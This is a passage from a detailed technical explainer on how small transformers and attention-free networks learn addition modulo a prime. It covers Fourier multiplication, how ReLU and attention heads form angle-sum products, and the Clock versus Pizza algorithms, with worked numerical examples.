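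The proof covers neurons that square their input, but the trained networks use ReLU. To connect the two, He and colleagues replaced the activation function of a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and eˣ, but dropped to 4.1% with x and 3.6% with x³, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing. The averaging argument predicts this difference. Shifting both u and v by half a turn reverses the sign of the pre-activation but leaves cos(u+v) unchanged. A function that changes sign with its input, such as x³, therefore cannot produce a cos(u+v) term, the only one that survives averaging.

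Another such function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues found that networks with tanh generalised very poorly, but Swaroop's reached 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs. In Swaroop's tanh networks, the output phase equalled the sum of the input phases in some neurons and differed from it by half a turn in others. Swaroop does not establish why, but the neurons may use a constant in their input. Tanh curves upwards around a negative constant, like x², and downwards around a positive one, like −x². The downward curve reverses the sign of cos(u+v), so the output phase would have to differ by half a turn to compensate. This would also explain why rebuilding the tanh networks without constants left them at 0.8% accuracy.

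### Five neurons on the clock face

Evenly spaced phases cancel far better than random ones, so a small group can already come close to the ideal average. Take five neurons at a single frequency with input phases of 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°, the same for both inputs, and output phases twice as large. For 8 + 5 on the clock face, where the inputs sit at 240° and 150°, the neurons respond as follows:

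| Input phase | Pre-activation | ReLU activation | Output phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.366 | 0 | 0° |
| 72° | −0.074 | 0 | 144° |
| 144° | 1.320 | 1.320 | 288° |
| 216° | 0.890 | 0.890 | 72° |
| 288° | −0.770 | 0 | 216° |

Only two neurons are active, and the score of c is 1.320 cos(30°c + 288°) + 0.890 cos(30°c + 72°). With infinitely many phases and the same total weight, it would be 0.750 cos(30°(c − 1)):

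| Answer c | Five ReLU neurons | Infinitely many phases |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.387 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.683 | 0.650 |
| **1** | **0.796** | **0.750** |
| 2 | 0.696 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.375 |

The correct answer gets the highest output. A sum of waves with the same frequency is a single wave, so an error in the cancellation can change only the height and position of the peak. Here the peak is 6% too high and less than one degree off. Over all possible inputs, its height varies between 94% and 111% of the ideal value, and its position is never off by more than about 1.5 degrees. Five squaring neurons with the same phases have no such error and give exactly 2.5 cos(30°(c − 1)) for 8 + 5. With squaring neurons, three evenly spaced phases would be enough.

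For ReLU, five is the smallest number of evenly spaced phases that works. Three phases leave the linear terms, and four leave part of a double-angle wave. Eight phases are worse than five, with a peak that is off by up to 3.2 degrees. Neurons with opposite phases have the same output weights and the same symmetric half, |x|/2, which is the useful part, so eight phases provide only four different versions of it.

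An error of 1.5 degrees is small enough even for P = 113, where neighbouring answers are 3.2 degrees apart. So five ReLU neurons at one frequency are enough to rank the correct answer first for every pair, although its lead can be less than a ten-thousandth of the peak's height. A trained network needs a larger lead, which additional frequencies provide. The network that Pearce and colleagues trained averaged six neurons per frequency, one more than the five needed here.

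## What was measured at the neurons of trained transformers

The trained networks in which researchers measured phases have no attention, so their neurons do all the multiplying. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied has attention heads, which form some products before the neurons receive any input. Nanda and colleagues tested its 512 ReLU neurons in five ways, all based on a single table of every neuron's activation for each of the 12,769 pairs of inputs.

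### What single neurons output

For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a degree-2 polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency w explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. The polynomial has nine terms, which Nanda listed in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023): a constant, the four single waves cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the four products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

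This is good evidence that most neurons work at a single frequency. If a neuron mixed all five key frequencies equally, no single frequency could explain nearly as much. The result is much weaker evidence of multiplication, because any neuron that applies ReLU to the sum of two equal waves would reach 96%. One with a constant of 0.5 would also pass the 85% mark on its linear terms alone. The reported percentages cover all nine terms together, so they do not show how much the products contribute.

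Nanda and colleagues then sorted the 433 neurons by frequency and looked at their output weights. The output weights of the 44 neurons at k = 14 vary with the answer c as cos(wc) and sin(wc) at the same frequency, and all other components are negligible. The same is true of the other groups at their own frequencies. Each group therefore affects the scores only at its own frequency, which the cancellation across phases requires.

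### What the output weights read

The second test covers the whole layer. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the neuron-logit map W_L over the possible answers c, which gives the amount of cos(wc) and sin(wc) in each neuron's output weights at every frequency w. A map rebuilt from only the five key frequencies differs from the original by less than 0.55% of its size.

The map therefore reduces to ten lists of 512 numbers, a cosine list u and a sine list v for each key frequency. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its entry in u and summing the results gives the amount of cos(wc) in the scores, and the same sum with v gives the amount of sin(wc). These lists are the directions onto which the output weights project the activations.

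In the example of the five neurons on the clock face, a neuron with output phase ψ has the entry cos ψ in u and −sin ψ in v. For 8 + 5, the two active neurons have activations of 1.320 and 0.890 and output phases of 288° and 72°. The weighted sums are 0.683 for u and 0.409 for v, which are the coordinates of an arrow at 31°, very close to 1 o'clock.

If the network uses the Fourier multiplication algorithm, the sum for u should follow cos(w(a+b)) over all pairs, and the sum for v should follow sin(w(a+b)). Nanda and colleagues computed both sums for every pair and broke them down into waves. The cosine directions gave the following results. The two middle columns come from applying the product-to-sum identities to the published coefficients:

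| k | cos(wa)cos(wb) | sin(wa)sin(wb) | Wave in a+b | Wave in a−b | Variance explained by the a+b wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6 | −43.6 | 44.1 | 0.5 | 93.2% |
| 35 | 40.7 | −43.6 | 42.2 | −1.5 | 96.8% |
| 41 | 44.8 | −44.8 | 44.8 | 0.0 | 97.0% |
| 42 | 64.6 | −68.5 | 66.6 | −2.0 | 96.4% |
| 52 | 60.5 | −65.5 | 63.0 | −2.5 | 97.4% |

The two products have nearly equal coefficients with opposite signs, so the wave in a−b is at most 4% as high as the wave in a+b. The sine directions give 93.5% to 98.2%, and their two coefficients agree to three figures at every frequency.

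That perfect agreement is less informative than it looks, because a network that treats a and b alike cannot produce sin(w(a−b)), which changes sign when they are swapped. Such a network can still produce cos(w(a−b)), which stays the same under the swap, so the evidence that the unwanted wave cancels comes from the cosine directions.

A network could give correct answers and still score lower on this test. If both numbers entered every ReLU neuron with the same phase, the height of the signal would vary with a−b as |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and a single angle-sum term would explain only 81% of the variance. The measured figure is 93% to 98%, so the signal in this network has nearly the same height for all pairs.

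### Replacing the activations

The other three tests change the activations and measure the effect on the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the neurons' activations | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with their nine-term formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
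| Keep only the waves in a+b from each formula | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Replacing the 433 neurons raises the loss by 3% and leaves accuracy unchanged. The other 79 neurons keep their original activations, so this test does not check any formula for them.

Keeping only the waves in a+b is a much larger change, because it discards the linear terms, which make up most of a typical ReLU neuron's output. Yet the loss falls by 77%, because the discarded terms largely cancel when summed over neurons, and what remains of them slightly disturbs the scores.

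The original network already gives the correct answer a probability of almost exactly 1, so its loss is tiny. At such small values, the loss shrinks exponentially as the correct answer's lead over the wrong ones grows. A 77% drop in loss therefore requires a lead of roughly 15 to grow by only about 1.5, or about a tenth.

Over the full set of pairs, the waves in the formula are uncorrelated. A least-squares fit therefore gives the formula exactly the same wave in a+b as the neuron it replaces. The projections had already shown that the output weights use little else, so the replacements could have failed only if something outside the formula had mattered for the answers. Their success rules that out, but it is not independent evidence for the formula's other terms, which the network does better without.

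The last two rows of the table mostly reflect the output weights. W_L consists almost entirely of the ten directions, so keeping only these barely changes the scores, while removing them leaves the scores with almost no information about the inputs. The loss then rises to 5.27, worse than giving every answer equal probability.

### The missing link between input and output

All five tests use the neurons' outputs after ReLU. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formulas to these outputs over all inputs, without using the neurons' input weights or biases.

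The tests therefore show what the MLP layer's activations contain, but not how the products in them form. Attention could have formed all the products before the neurons passed them on, or the bend in ReLU could have formed them from single waves. Any combination of the two that produces the same activations would give the same five results. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing each neuron's pre-activation with its activation, or calculating forward from the input weights. Swaroop's rebuilt networks, for example, kept ReLU and idealised the weights around it, so the products still had to form at the neurons.

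Nanda acknowledged this in the AXRP interview. He said he first runs all inputs through the network and then removes directions from the resulting table of activations. At that point, he said, "I no longer care about how these were computed", and he called it reasonable to object to this. *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, an undated set of informal reader's notes, raises the same objection. The projections show that a+b is present by the end of the network, which was already clear from its accuracy, but not how the network computes it.

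The main argument of the 2023 paper, however, depends little on where the products come from. Nanda and colleagues explained grokking with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the scores except a constant and the waves in a+b at the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies from the scores.

Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes over the data, the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Excluded loss rose during this period, which means the network relied increasingly on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had memorised. Restricted loss began to fall well before the test loss did. The researchers concluded that the general method forms gradually and that the sudden jump in accuracy on unseen pairs comes later, when weight decay removes what the network had memorised. This conclusion depends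 on which waves carry the answer, which their tests established well, and not on whether attention or ReLU produced those waves.

### Repeats in other networks

Nanda and colleagues trained four more transformers of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network used three or four key frequencies, and the frequencies differed between networks. The projections again gave the angle-sum terms, which explained between 92.7% and 99.3% of the variance. Among the legible results, the pair of coefficients with the most unequal magnitudes was 309.1 and −338.7, which leaves a wave in a−b about 5% as high as the main wave.

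Removing the key frequencies from the scores of these networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies reduced it by about 70%. These checks confirm the output side of the algorithm in all five networks, but the neuron-by-neuron fits and replacements come only from the main network.

The researchers also repeated the projections in 27 networks with other settings. Dropout, which appears in the last two rows, switches off randomly chosen neurons during training:

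| Networks | Number | Average variance explained by one angle-sum term |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus 109 | 5 | 95% to 98% |
| Modulus 53 | 5 | 90% to 98% |
| 40% to 90% of pairs used for training | 6 | 83% to 99% |
| Two layers | 5 | 72% to 95% |
| Dropout of 50% | 3 | 86% to 89% |
| Dropout of 20% | 3 | 65% to 71% |

In some of these networks, individual directions differ widely from the average. The network trained on 40% of the pairs averages 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points across its directions, so at least one direction must be below 50%. Nanda and colleagues concluded that all these networks use some variation of the algorithm, but the clean angle-sum terms of the main network do not appear in all of them.

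Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other mathematical group operations, such as applying two rearrangements of five objects in succession. In their generalised algorithm, the network represents each element as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations whose entries are cosines and sines, so the algorithm reduces to Fourier multiplication.

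They trained two kinds of network on addition modulo 113, with four random starts each. One was the same type of transformer as before. The other had no attention, and its 128 ReLU neurons had no constants, so ReLU had to do all the multiplying. Unlike the earlier fits, their measurements separate waves in one input from waves in a+b:

| | Waves in a or b alone | Waves in a+b | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
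| Idealised ReLU neuron, no constant | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| Trained networks without attention | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| Trained transformers | 75% | 17% | 8% |

The first row follows from the expansion of ReLU(cos u + cos v). The networks without attention come close to it, which supports the idea that their neurons get the wave in a+b from the bend in ReLU. The rest is smaller than predicted, perhaps because many of the key frequencies in these networks are doubles of others, such as 7 and 14 or 22 and 44. A double-frequency wave that one neuron produces as a by-product then counts as a wave at another key frequency.

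The larger share of a+b waves in the transformers could come from products that attention supplies. But these neurons also have constants, and a negative constant increases the product's share by itself. The percentages are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

A ReLU neuron that receives only two single waves produces waves in a+b and a−b of equal height. But Chughtai and colleagues describe the earlier nine-term fits as having only seven independent terms: a constant and two waves each in a, b and a+b. If that were exactly right, single neurons in the transformer would contain no waves in a−b, and ReLU acting on single waves could not be the whole explanation. Nanda spoke of nine independent patterns in each group of neurons, which would include the waves in a−b. Publishing each neuron's coefficients for these waves would help settle the question.

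When Nanda and colleagues kept only the waves in a+b at the key frequencies, the loss of their main network fell by 77%. But when Chughtai and colleagues applied the corresponding restriction to their transformers, the average loss on addition rose from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.021. A loss of 0.021 still corresponds to a probability of about 98% for the correct answer, and they count this as unaffected performance. One possible cause of the difference is that their procedure left out weak frequencies that the networks use.

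Chughtai and colleagues also directly replaced neurons' activations with entries of the product matrix, in a network that combines rearrangements of five objects. This cut the loss by 70%. The substituted values already contained the product, so this test has the same limitation as the earlier replacements.

In the same network, they traced one multiplication all the way from the input weights to the output. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, which a sign of +1 or −1 can represent, and the sign of a combination is the product of the two signs s and t. Seven neurons handle this calculation. Their input weights are simple enough to read directly, and they apply ReLU to s + t, −s − t, s − t or t − s. Adding the neurons in pairs gives |s + t| and |s − t|, and the output weights have opposite signs for the two pairs, which leads to

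|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

This is 2 − 0 = 2 when s = t = 1, and 0 − 2 = −2 when s = 1 and t = −1. In these neurons, s, t and st each account for a third of the variance, as the formula ½(1 + s + t + st) for ReLU predicts. As with square waves, the result is exact only because s and t take two values, so the explanation does not directly apply to the cosine waves of addition modulo 113.

### A diffusion model that multiplies before the GELU

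Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) use the projection test again in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. They trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images by removing noise, to add modulo 23. Handwritten letters from A to W stand for the numbers. The model receives images of two letters and generates an image of the letter for their sum. In the set-up closest to the earlier work, each number always has the same image, and a single transformer layer with 2,048 GELU neurons generates the answer in one step.

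The model uses frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At frequency k = 1, the projection has a coefficient of 138,910 for cos(wa)cos(wb) and −139,849 for sin(wa)sin(wb). At each of the four frequencies, a single angle-sum term explains 87% to 96% of the variance.

Kim and colleagues measured the Fourier terms in the pre-activations, before the GELU. The products already dominate there, and the single waves have largely disappeared. The weighted sum that produces the pre-activations cannot create products, and Kim and colleagues trace the products to the preceding attention layer. Their result therefore does not replicate the neuron measurements in a GELU network, although the coefficients look similar.

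Kim and colleagues also chose the directions for their projections differently. Their model outputs an image, so it has no neuron-logit map to read the directions from. They estimated the directions from activations recorded while the place for the answer held the correct image. Directions estimated this way reflect how the layer varies with the correct answer, so it is less surprising that projecting onto them gives waves in a+b.

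Kim and colleagues also looked at the same neurons after the GELU, where the signal spreads from the four frequencies to many others. A non-linear function can add frequencies like this even when attention has already combined the waves. For example, squaring cos(w(a+b)) gives a constant and a wave at twice the frequency. They suggest that this step prepares the information for drawing the letter.

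## How attention shares the multiplying, and what changes when it is held constant

An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors that depend on a and b. Because the weights also depend on a and b, the head can form products itself. In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues analyse how the four heads of their main transformer do this.

### Products inside an attention head

Each head has a table with one score for every number. At the equals sign, a function called softmax turns the scores of a and b into two positive weights that add up to 1: A for a and 1 − A for b. (The equals sign itself gets 0.1% to 0.4% of the attention on average, and removing this does not affect performance.) The head then averages two value vectors, v(a) and v(b):

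A v(a) + (1 − A) v(b) = ½[v(a) + v(b)] + (A − ½)[v(a) − v(b)]

The first term on the right only passes waves along. Any products come from the second.

In each head, a wave at one key frequency explains 92% to 99% of the variance in the scores. The softmax of two scores is an S-shaped function of their difference. The differences range from about −5 to 5, where the curve flattens at both ends, but a straight line still explains 97.5% of the variance. The weight is therefore close to one half plus a difference of two waves:

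A ≈ ½ + γ[cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ)]

The heights γ below follow from the published coefficients:

| Head | Frequency k | Height γ | Variance of A explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.30 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 42 | 0.26 | 97.9% |

To see how this creates a product, set θ to zero and take an entry of the value vector that follows sin(wx). The second term of the average is then

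γ[cos(wa) − cos(wb)][sin(wa) − sin(wb)] = ½γ[sin(2wa) + sin(2wb)] − γ sin(w(a+b))

The last part is an angle-sum term, and later weights can reverse its sign. An entry that follows cos(wx) gives −2γ cos(wa)cos(wb) instead, which contains waves in both a−b and a+b. With γ = 0.29, the angle-sum term makes up about 14% of the sine entry's variance, and the single waves make up 79%. A head of this kind therefore multiplies about as well as the idealised ReLU neuron, whose wave in a+b makes up 11%.

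Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing the softmax with the best-fitting straight line. The loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. The fitted waves of head 0 give weights from −0.09 to 1.09, outside the softmax's range of 0 to 1, so the network does not need the softmax's curve. This test is more informative than replacing neuron activations, because the network still has to compute the product.

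Only heads 0 and 2 form products this way. Their value vectors consist almost entirely of waves at the frequency of their attention weights. Heads 1 and 3 have nearly identical value vectors, with waves at all five key frequencies, but opposite attention patterns. When one gives more weight to a, the other gives more to b, so their outputs add up to roughly v(a) + v(b) and the products cancel. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these two heads amplify the input waves. They suspect that weight decay keeps the embedding table small and that the heads make up for it.

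### How much ReLU contributes

Nanda and colleagues did not measure how much attention and ReLU each contribute to the multiplying, and no later study appears to have done so for their network. Setting all the heads to zero raises the loss to 24.3, but this removes all information about a and b as well as any multiplying by attention, so the increase does not measure attention's share of the multiplying.

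The frequencies in the table partly answer this. To form cos(wa)cos(wb), a head needs a wave of frequency w in both its attention weights and its values. No head's attention weights contain a wave at k = 14 or k = 41, so ReLU must form nearly all the products at these two frequencies. It probably does so at k = 42 as well, because the products of heads 1 and 3 cancel. At k = 35 and k = 52, both attention and ReLU can contribute. Yet the angle-sum terms are almost as clean at k = 14, 41 and 42 as they are at k = 35 and 52.

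Nanda wrote in 2022 that the network multiplied with both attention and ReLU, and that there was some competition between the two during training. He listed this among his unexplained observations. The always-on neurons that puzzled him may be related. They cannot create products. They can pass on the products that heads 0 and 2 have formed, but nobody has tested whether they do.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* gives a more direct measurement for a different transformer with trained attention, which Zhong and colleagues had published. It analyses the pre-activations of the transformer's neurons at one frequency, k = 21. Two dimensions explain more than 99% of their variance, and the points form the filled disc that results from adding two points on a circle. Almost nothing in these pre-activations is a product, so the products at this frequency must come from ReLU. In other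 trained-attention networks, the same paper reports some neurons whose input also contained a second-order wave, and it describes attention as a weak non-linearity. By contrast, in the diffusion model of Kim and colleagues, products already dominated before the GELU. How much of the multiplying happens before the activation function evidently varies between networks.

### Networks in which only neurons can multiply

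If a network has no attention, any products must come from the neurons. Nanda trained such a network in 2022, with two layers and 256 neurons, using ReLU or GELU. It learned modular addition and, by his account, used the same algorithm. The neurons formed a group for every possible frequency, with three to seven neurons in each, and their input and output weights contained few waves. These group sizes are close to five, the number of evenly spaced phases that a single ReLU frequency needs. Nanda mentioned the result only briefly and gave no measurements of the products.

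*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) also found waves in attention-free networks, with modulus 97. The five strongest frequencies accounted for 75.6% of the embedding table's energy with ReLU and 74.7% with GELU, compared with 98.5% in a transformer. The comparison is rough because it uses one run per network and the transformer's five include frequency 0, which is a constant. Finding waves in the embedding also does not show how the network multiplies them.

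Zhong and colleagues kept the transformer but held its attention constant using a setting called the attention rate, which mixes the usual attention weights with equal weights for all positions. At a rate of 1, attention is normal, and at 0 the weights are constant. (Yip and colleagues describe the scale in reverse.) With constant attention, a head can only add v(a) and v(b), so the rest of the network is a layer of ReLU neurons between two linear maps. The task was addition modulo 59, and the standard-size transformers had 512 neurons.

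### The difference factor

In Nanda's attention-free network and in the constant-attention transformers, the same weights read a and b. Both numbers therefore enter each neuron with the same phase φ, and the sum formula gives the pre-activation as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

The first cosine does not depend on φ, so it is the same for every neuron at this frequency. Call it D. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the size of D can move outside:

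ReLU(2D cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) = 2|D| ReLU(± cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))

The sign matches that of D. ReLU turns the cosine into the sum of a constant, the original half-angle wave, a wave at twice its frequency, cos(w(a+b) + 2φ), and smaller terms. Flipping the sign shifts the half-angle wave by half a turn but shifts the doubled wave by a full turn, which leaves it unchanged. This removes the problem that makes a linear network fail.

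When the output phase is 2φ and the phases are spread evenly, the average contribution of a neuron to the score of c is

(2/(3π)) |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the score of the Fourier multiplication algorithm multiplied by the difference factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The coefficient 2/(3π) is about 0.212. The difference factor averages 2/π over all pairs (a, b), so the mean height is 0.135, the value for independent phases.

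ReLU's inexact multiplication might seem to be the cause of the difference factor, but a neuron that squares its input has the same problem:

(2D cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)]

The factor is now squared, which makes it even smaller for unfavourable pairs. It depends on a−b because the two inputs share a phase. If the input phases are independent, the factor is zero for different pairs in different neurons, and averaging over neurons evens out the height.

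For squaring neurons, this factor is equivalent to the extra peaks He and colleagues found at c = 2a and c = 2b, because cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) is the average of cos(w(2a−c)) and cos(w(2b−c)).

### When the factor is near zero

On the clock face, 7 and 1 sit opposite each other, and so do 8 and 2. The arrows in each pair cancel, so every neuron with a shared phase receives zero from both pairs. No later step at this frequency can distinguish 7 + 1 from 8 + 2, even though they have different answers.

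An odd modulus has no exactly opposite numbers, but some pairs come close. One of Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention networks, which they call Model A, mainly uses the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, modulo 59. For 30 + 4, the difference is 26, and the factors are

| Frequency k | Difference factor for 30 + 4 |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.530 |
| 44 | 0.339 |

The wave at k = 17 contributes almost nothing here. If all three waves have the same height, the correct answer, 34, scores 0.896, and the best wrong answers, 14 and 54, score 0.822. The network can still add 30 and 4, but the correct answer leads by only 0.07. For 17 + 17, all three factors are 1, and the lead is 1.06, about 14 times larger.

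### Clock and Pizza

Zhong and colleagues call the method with the difference factor the Pizza, to distinguish it from Nanda and colleagues' Clock. For a given answer, the midpoints between the points for a and b lie on a line through the centre of the circle, inside two opposite slices. They say the Pizza requires only absolute values, whereas the Clock requires multiplication.

Their example relies on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Applied to the midpoint, it gives

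½|cos(wa) + cos(wb)| − ½|sin(wa) + sin(wb)| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b))

A copy rotated by 45 degrees gives the sine. For 8 + 5 on the clock face, the two results are 0.500 and 0.259. These are the coordinates of an arrow at 27 degrees, close to the 30 degrees of 1 o'clock. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, so the whole calculation uses eight neurons with evenly spaced phases.

The absolute value |cos u + cos v| contains the product cos u cos v, which is where ReLU neurons get their products, so multiplication and absolute value are not sharply distinct. The two methods differ in whether the height of the signal depends on a−b. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by this pattern in the scores rather than by the circuit that produces it.

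"The Clock and the Pizza" compares Model A with Model B, which has trained attention, on two measures. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect a score in the same way. It is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same difference a−b, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference almost completely determines the score.

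| Measure | Model A, constant attention | Model B, trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Model A's symmetric gradients are weak evidence about what it learned. Constant attention adds the two value vectors, so the design alone makes the gradients equal, apart from the effect of a side path that carries b a second time. The low distance irrelevance is more informative because it directly reflects the difference factor.

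Zhong and colleagues then restricted the embedding table to one circle at a time, which isolates a single frequency, and compared all of Model A's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance, and the Clock formula 75.4% to 75.6%. Because the two formulas differ only by the factor, the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the scores followed the Pizza formula exactly, so its result does not mean that the network is three-quarters Clock.

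As the difference factor predicts, Model A's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a−b when only one circle was left, while Model B's did not depend on a−b.

### From the weights to the doubled wave

Zhong and colleagues also traced the calculation forward from the weights, which the tests on Nanda's transformer did not do. They used a network without attention that adds the two embeddings and has two ReLU layers. Removing the second ReLU left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss, so the products had to form in the first layer.

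For one circle, they wrote out the input weights, constants and output weights of all 44 neurons. They used these numbers to calculate the combined output as the input moved once around the circle. The output closely followed 8 cos(2t + 2), where t is the angle of the input, so the neurons had doubled the frequency. The input was a single wave, and ReLU was the only non-linear operation between it and the doubled wave.

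All 44 constants are positive, between 0.085 and 0.273. When a and b are nearly opposite, their sum is small enough that these constants keep every neuron on. The doubled wave therefore vanishes slightly before the difference factor reaches zero.

### Between constant and full attention

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with attention rates between 0 and 1 to see when each method appears. At a fixed width of 128, networks with low rates had the symmetric gradients and low distance irrelevance of the Pizza, while networks with high rates looked like the Clock. In wider networks, the switch from the Pizza to the Clock happened at a higher attention rate. They suggest that extra width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight remains a single number. Runs with GELU gave very similar results.

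These plots leave out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had embeddings that formed clean circles, and with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Full attention does not always produce a Clock. After several attempts at width 1,024, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with full attention, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In another network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

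Their attention-free networks show more clearly that the shared phase matters. These networks could multiply only with ReLU. When a network added the two embeddings before its single ReLU layer, the scores depended strongly on a−b. When it instead placed the embeddings side by side, so that each neuron had separate weights for a and b, distance irrelevance was generally very high. Giving a and b different embedding tables but still adding them made little difference. This is expected if the two circles share a plane, because different tables can then shift one circle against the other, but only by the same amount for all neurons. The factor therefore still vanishes, at a different value of a−b.

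*On the geometry and topology of representations* challenges the division into Clock and Pizza with a larger experiment, which trained 703 networks of each of four types: constant attention, trained attention, added embeddings and side-by-side embeddings. In the first three types, most neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, as they would with equal phases. In the networks with side-by-side embeddings, the peaks were spread across all differences between a and b. The paper concludes that constant and trained attention lead to the same algorithm, and that the Clock does not occur naturally.

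They also recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' measures, using every combination of a, b and c for gradient symmetricity. The networks with added and side-by-side embeddings lay near opposite extremes, so they argue that the measures mainly detect whether neurons have equal phases. Networks with trained attention covered a wide range in between, and neither measure always separated them from networks with constant attention. The distributions still differed. On a statistical distance that reached about 1.3 between added and side-by-side embeddings, constant and trained attention were 0.21 apart for distance irrelevance and 0.78 apart for gradient symmetricity. Trained attention therefore changes how the network responds to its inputs, even if most neurons look alike.

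*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), by Gavin McCracken and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion from two of Zhong and colleagues' networks. After they reordered the inputs to remove differences in frequency, neurons from the Pizza network looked the same as neurons that simply add two waves before ReLU. Whole frequency groups also affected the scores in much the same way in the Pizza and Clock networks.

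### How networks handle opposite pairs

Using several frequencies is the simplest remedy, because numbers opposite at one frequency are usually not opposite at another. In Model A, one circle alone gives 32.8% accuracy. For three circles, Zhong and colleagues report 91.4% when they keep the first six principal components of the embedding, and 99.7% when they keep the three main circles. Model B reaches 100% with its first six components.

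Model A also has a second set of circles at twice the main frequencies. Adding two waves at frequency 2w gives the angle w(a+b) directly, without any doubling by ReLU. With a negative output weight, the contribution is

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

For opposite numbers, cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so this term boosts the correct answer most where the main signal vanishes. For equal numbers it works against the correct answer, but the main signal is strongest there. If the extra wave is 0.42 times as high as the main one, it removes about 95% of the variance in the difference factor, and the combined height stays between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of falling to zero. For 30 + 4, the extra wave would restore the signal missing at k = 17.

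Zhong and colleagues call this an accompanying pizza. When they isolated each extra circle, the formula explained 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the scores. The trained network is still 99.7% accurate without these circles. In a constant-attention network after 600 passes over the data, removing such a circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles form early to cover the weak pairs, and that weight decay later shrinks them.

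Yip and colleagues found a larger role for the doubled frequency in their constant-attention transformers. Across their additional runs, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one in about 84% of neurons. Its input phase was about twice the main phase plus half a turn, and the half turn produces the minus sign in the formula. The doubled-frequency correction doesn't require multiplication, so even the linear half of ReLU can pass it through. This correction brings the scores closer to the Clock formula than to the Pizza formula, even though attention is constant.

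A similar correction may occur in Nanda and colleagues' transformer. At k = 14 and k = 41, only heads 1 and 3 carry the waves to the neurons. If these heads simply add the waves of a and b, both numbers enter with the same phase, and the difference factor should make the angle-sum terms much less clean than they are. Something must even out the signal at these frequencies, but the published measurements do not identify it.

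## The sum over neurons as a numerical integral

Zhong and colleagues wrote out every weight of 44 neurons and ran the input once around the circle to show that the neurons together double its frequency. This doesn't explain why the sum is a clean wave. Yip and colleagues found an explanation that applies to any such group. They treat the neurons at one frequency as a sample from a continuous range of phases, so that the sum over neurons approximates an integral that can be solved exactly.

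### One phase per neuron

Yip and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, each with constant attention and 512 ReLU neurons. They studied one, the main model, in detail. The other 150 differ only in their random starting weights and in which 80% of the pairs they were trained on. The main model adds every pair correctly and uses the key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

Because attention is constant, a and b enter each neuron with the same phase φ. The main model's weights show three regularities:

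- For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% of the variance in the output weights. It is almost always the same frequency in both.
- The output phase is almost exactly 2φ. At k = 12, a straight line explains more than 99% of the variance in this relation (an R² above 0.99).
- The phases cover the whole circle. At k = 12, neighbouring phases are 0.054 radians apart on average, or about 3 degrees, which implies about 116 neurons.

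At k = 12, the gaps between the trained phases have a standard deviation of 0.049, which is close to their mean. The same would be true of independent random phases, so by this measure the trained phases are hardly more regular than random ones.

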